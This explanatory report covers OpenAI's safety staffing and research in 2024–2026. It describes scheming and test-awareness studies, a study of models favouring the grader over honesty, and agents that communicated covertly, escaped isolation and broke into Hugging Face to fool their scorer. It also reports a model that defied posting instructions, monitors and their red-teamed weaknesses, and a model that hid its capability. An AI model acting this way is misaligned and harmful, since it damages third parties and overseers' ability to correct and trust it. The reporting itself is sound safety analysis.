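On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI confirmed their departure. A spokesperson said the company's investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

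Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

They denied mishandling anything or leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model was causing security concerns. In the letter, they also asked OpenAI to ensure that people could still monitor its most advanced models, and to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, and wrote that colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

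The three described the reasons for their dismissals in separate posts, which Forlini (2026) compares in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

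OpenAI replied the next day that it stood by the dismissals and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said, in a statement carried by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas and agreed with them that monitoring was important. It was also finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It told Fortune there had been a pattern of violations, but did not connect them to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

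Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be accurate. An employee who briefs an auditor must constantly decide how much to disclose, and the company may honestly think he went too far. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a very similar dispute over a document he had shared with outside researchers. Wang says her case had nothing to do with METR, so a single motive is less likely to explain all three dismissals, unless OpenAI was looking for reasons to remove people it already distrusted.

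The effect on other staff does not depend much on who is right. OpenAI gave no specific reasons in public, so colleagues who also talk to auditors can't tell which behaviour to avoid and are likely to share less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules for talking to auditors and by signing the contracts it promised.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which he thought had become too dangerous as AI grew more capable. He proposed that AI companies copy nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research and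 testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", much as Chen had described the schedule in July. Chen thought a better organisation could cope with that pace, whereas Robinson thought the pace was the problem.

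### Hollowed out or spread through the company

An article on the legal site Lawfare, written after Superalignment closed, argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. On that view, each later reorganisation weakened the company's safety work further. OpenAI has said since May 2024 that it was spreading safety work through the company. News of a closed team is consistent with both explanations, so it helps to consider what else we would expect to see if each were true.

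| Measure | If OpenAI hollowed out safety | If OpenAI spread it through the company |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Falls, or grows much more slowly than the company | Holds up or rises, even as separate teams close |
| Authority over launches | Safety staff cannot delay a model that executives want to release | Safety staff in research and product teams can delay a model or change it |
| Leaders' tenure | Leaders leave quickly and their jobs stay empty | Leaders stay, or the work carries on when they go |

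Headcount figures are evidence against the simple claim that OpenAI hollowed out its safety staff. According to Axios' figures, the three technical safety teams had between 34 and 44 people in December 2023. Olson's figure for early 2026 is about 200, roughly five times as many. She counted people who worked on safety full-time, so if OpenAI did spread safety work more widely, her figure leaves out engineers who did it part-time.

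But the two figures may not cover the same jobs. OpenAI also grew quickly, and safety's share of its staff rose only if the company grew less than about fivefold. Both figures include product safety, and nobody has updated Kokotajlo's narrower count of AGI safety staff, so that group could have shrunk while the total grew.

The leaders' short tenures give the critics more support. In the three years from December 2023, Preparedness had a single head for only about 20 months in total: at least seven under Madry, eight under Candela and five under Scandinaro. Heidecke spent about 20 months in the Safety Systems job, longer than anyone else in the table above stayed in one job after May 2024. Schulman led alignment research for about three months.

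Short tenures were common across OpenAI, though. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left in 2026, and the chief revenue officer announced her exit after eight months. A source told Axios that the departures were a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, but said a young industry may still be working out where safety checks belong. The turnover is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI singled out safety. It can still do harm, because a new leader has to learn what the company has promised and what earlier staff warned about, and some of that knowledge leaves with the previous leader.

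The record on the safety teams' authority changed in 2026. The nine days for GPT-4o and the missing report for GPT-4.1 suggest that OpenAI usually put the launch date first in 2024 and 2025. In early August 2026, it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the "critical" level. OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out further development at that level without better safeguards, and the company seems to have followed this rule even though doing so was expensive.

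Altman told the reporter Alex Heath that he thought it was "a good time to slow down". OpenAI had paused training of Astra for two weeks because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and it was holding back a larger training run until new safeguards were ready. It had also moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, according to the interview as quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. He gave no figure to compare with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute. Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved an Astra launch because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

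These actions are evidence that OpenAI had a working safety process. They happened after Heidecke had left and Scandinaro had changed jobs, which suggests that the testing did not depend on one or two leaders. The Next Web also reasonably argues that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, so moving the experts closer to the engineers may have helped.

OpenAI had the staff to find serious problems in 2026, but it is much less clear that they had the power to stop a launch themselves. OpenAI did not say who made the August decision, and Altman explained the pause in public. By then, agents built by his company had attacked another business, members of Congress were demanding answers and a British regulator was watching, so he had good reasons to slow down whatever his safety team thought. It is unknown whether Jain or Glaese could hold back a model that Altman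 wanted to release, since no such disagreement has become public.

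## What safety research OpenAI's remaining and new staff produced

Leo Gao and Bowen Baker, who worked on the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong paper, were still publishing safety research at OpenAI in November 2025. Three others who worked on the paper and are not known to have left, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar, are harder to trace. Other OpenAI staff, often working with outside researchers, studied models that deceive people or tailor their behavior to whatever is scoring them.

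### Gao and Baker's sparse models

A language model is a network of units called neurons, joined by weights that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. In an ordinary model, each neuron has many connections and tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it very hard to trace how the model reached an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with far fewer connections by repeatedly setting all but the largest weights to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left.

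They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its answers accurate, and called what was left a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening mark, another identified whether it was single or double, and a later part of the model copied that information to the place where the quoted text ended.

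When the researchers deleted only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task. In one model, the circuit that decided whether a list needed one closing bracket or two averaged a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. For example, two opening brackets among 10 symbols would give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 would give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

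The models in the study were tiny. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Inkling, the model from Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters. The researchers thought sparse models would probably never match the most capable models because they were so inefficient. They had some early success linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one.

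OpenAI released the models and code so that others could check the work. A follow-up from outside the company, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), cites a critique of such circuits with the phrase "may be interpretable yet unfaithful" in its title. An unfaithful circuit solves the task differently from the full model, so understanding it would not explain what the model does.

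All six authors worked at OpenAI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, appears to be the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025 OpenAI published a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The study tested whether training could reduce scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Apollo Research summarises the work in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

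The researchers wrote a short set of rules against covert action and trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about the rules before acting. They tested the models in varied new situations designed to bring out covert behaviour. In o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

That is a large drop, but the models could often recognise that they were being tested. A model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in ordinary use, so the true improvement could be smaller. The Decoder reported that this raised doubts about the reliability of the results. The problem also affects future work, because more capable models are usually better at recognising tests.

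### Models that side with the grader

The next joint study with Apollo, published in July 2026, dealt with a related problem. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended, the two kinds of model act identically, so no ordinary test can tell them apart.

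In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

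Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a model might not have believed some of the more implausible invented preferences, and a capable model might have recognised the statement as part of a test.

The researchers did this with two checkpoints (versions of o3 saved earlier and later in the same training run). The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

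| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint broke the promise less often in the second condition, where the documents stated that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished, and the choice was often explicit in its written reasoning. A model that followed the leaders would have broken the promise more often in that condition.

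A simpler explanation would be that more training made o3 more responsive to anyone's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested this with 14 coding tests in which the documents attributed different programming-style preferences to the grader, users and developers. Over the training run, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with another party's. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, o3's behaviour changed comparatively little.

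They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that customers used. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others. Still, the study gives a good reason to distrust high scores on alignment tests. A model that is good at guessing what graders reward will also score well, and further training may only improve its guesses.

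### Outside partners

None of the people publicly named as leaving OpenAI's safety and policy teams in 2024 were among the eight people who wrote the reward-seeking study, or the five researchers from METR and Redwood Research who carried out two investigations at OpenAI in 2026. This is partly because many of those who left went to Anthropic, and a company is unlikely to show its unfinished models to a competitor's staff.

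The partnerships gave Apollo access that few outsiders have had. Apollo could study checkpoints from the middle of a training run, which OpenAI does not sell. Much of the expertise in testing for deception came from Apollo, so it is hard to credit the results to OpenAI's own safety staff.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident tested OpenAI's safety work much more severely. On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

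*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI used only internally, which did much of the work.

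Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the problems, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway. This closely resembles the behaviour Højmark and colleagues had measured in o3, though it occurred in different models and had far more serious results.

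OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Its agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways as early as May.

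On 20 July 2026, the day before it accepted responsibility, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The article described an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods and had repeatedly tried to get around its restrictions. In one case, the model posted its results on a public website after staff had told it to post them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then.

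That statement may have been accurate, because it concerned one model in everyday internal use, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation with weaker safeguards. But it means OpenAI had identified the general danger and built a defence against it before the attack, and had not applied that defence everywhere its models were running. The July failure happened at least partly because OpenAI did not use what its staff had already learned.

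OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate. Wijk and colleagues worked on its premises for six days in total, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack.

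### Monitoring since the attack

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, describes how the company monitors its own agents. Probes read signals from inside a model as it works, an AI reviewer checks its activity, and further AI systems investigate anything suspicious before people respond. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released after the attack. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several weaknesses found during three weeks of testing an earlier version of the system. OpenAI said it had patched them, but METR had not checked the fixes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

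Much of this monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Gizmodo reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now" and that he was "deeply worried" about losing it. OpenAI promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a limit it did not define.

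In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI called the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. If the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

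### A grade of C

OpenAI came second of nine companies in the latest *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), behind Anthropic and ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the index and had seven experts grade the companies in six areas.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C |
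| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ the previous winter. OpenAI did better than any other company on risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, it did as badly as Anthropic, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They also objected to relying on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning, since "detection is not prevention". That criticism applies to much of the research described above.

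The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Its recommendations to OpenAI included assessing the risks of internal use before a model is widely used within the company, rather than afterwards, and removing the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

The index is only a rough guide to the quality of a company's research because most of it concerns policies, disclosures and governance. A company could raise its grade by publishing a clearer safety framework without learning anything new about alignment.

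### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI argues that no set of tests can anticipate everything a new model might do, so a company has to release models gradually, watch them closely and improve its safeguards as problems appear. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI wrote that the models' actions were unintended and that the safeguards it uses for public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI also says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacking cases it has seen.

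The company became more open about failures after the attack. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. In December it published *How we measure alignment* (2026), which covers tests, monitoring and auditors' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short.

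Critics doubt that OpenAI has understood the problem. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of some of OpenAI's planned changes but complained that the company treated the attack as a mostly ordinary engineering failure. He also objected that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, whereas METR's quoted a great deal.

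An online essay, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, argues that OpenAI has made at least three serious mistakes in alignment training. The first was GPT-4o's excessive flattery of users, which the essay attributes to training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the flattery much worse.

Gradual release can reveal problems that tests miss, as OpenAI argues, but this helps only if someone notices the problems in time. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. A good test of the later reforms would be whether OpenAI catches the next serious failure itself and stops it before it affects anyone else.

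### What the departures can explain

No one can tell from these publications what the Superalignment team would have achieved if it had stayed together. The o3 model and the agents of 2026 did not exist when the team closed, so its members could not have run the same experiments then, and nobody knows which experiments they would have chosen later. Those who went to Anthropic had different models, colleagues and amounts of computing power, so their results there are a poor guide to what they would have done at OpenAI. Papers also leave out some of a safety team's work, since a researcher who improves a training run or fixes a monitor may have nothing to publish.

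Some of the old programme continued. In 2023 the team planned to look for troubling features inside models and to train misaligned models on purpose to check its methods. Gao and Baker's study served the first aim, and the reward-seeking study used models trained to cheat, much as the second required. This suggests that alignment research at OpenAI didn't end in 2024, though the company might have learned more, or learned it sooner, if its former staff had stayed.

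Nobody has published evidence that the departures caused the attack on Hugging Face. The known causes include weak isolation, impossible tasks and monitoring that failed to alert staff in time. A larger or more experienced safety team might well have fixed some of these. But the people who left might never have dealt with the security of a test environment even if they had stayed, since many of them worked on supervising future superhuman systems. The case for a link would be stronger if records showed that one of them had proposed the missing monitoring and that the work stopped when they left.

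According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation of the models' behaviour would require investigators to interview staff, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. This work could identify which part of the training made the agents try so persistently to fool the scorer, and the interviews could establish whether anyone at OpenAI had warned about it.

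The comparison with Anthropic is another reason for caution. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the answers to a task and then hid how well it could do. This incident was far smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but it happened at the company that had hired the most departing OpenAI safety researchers.
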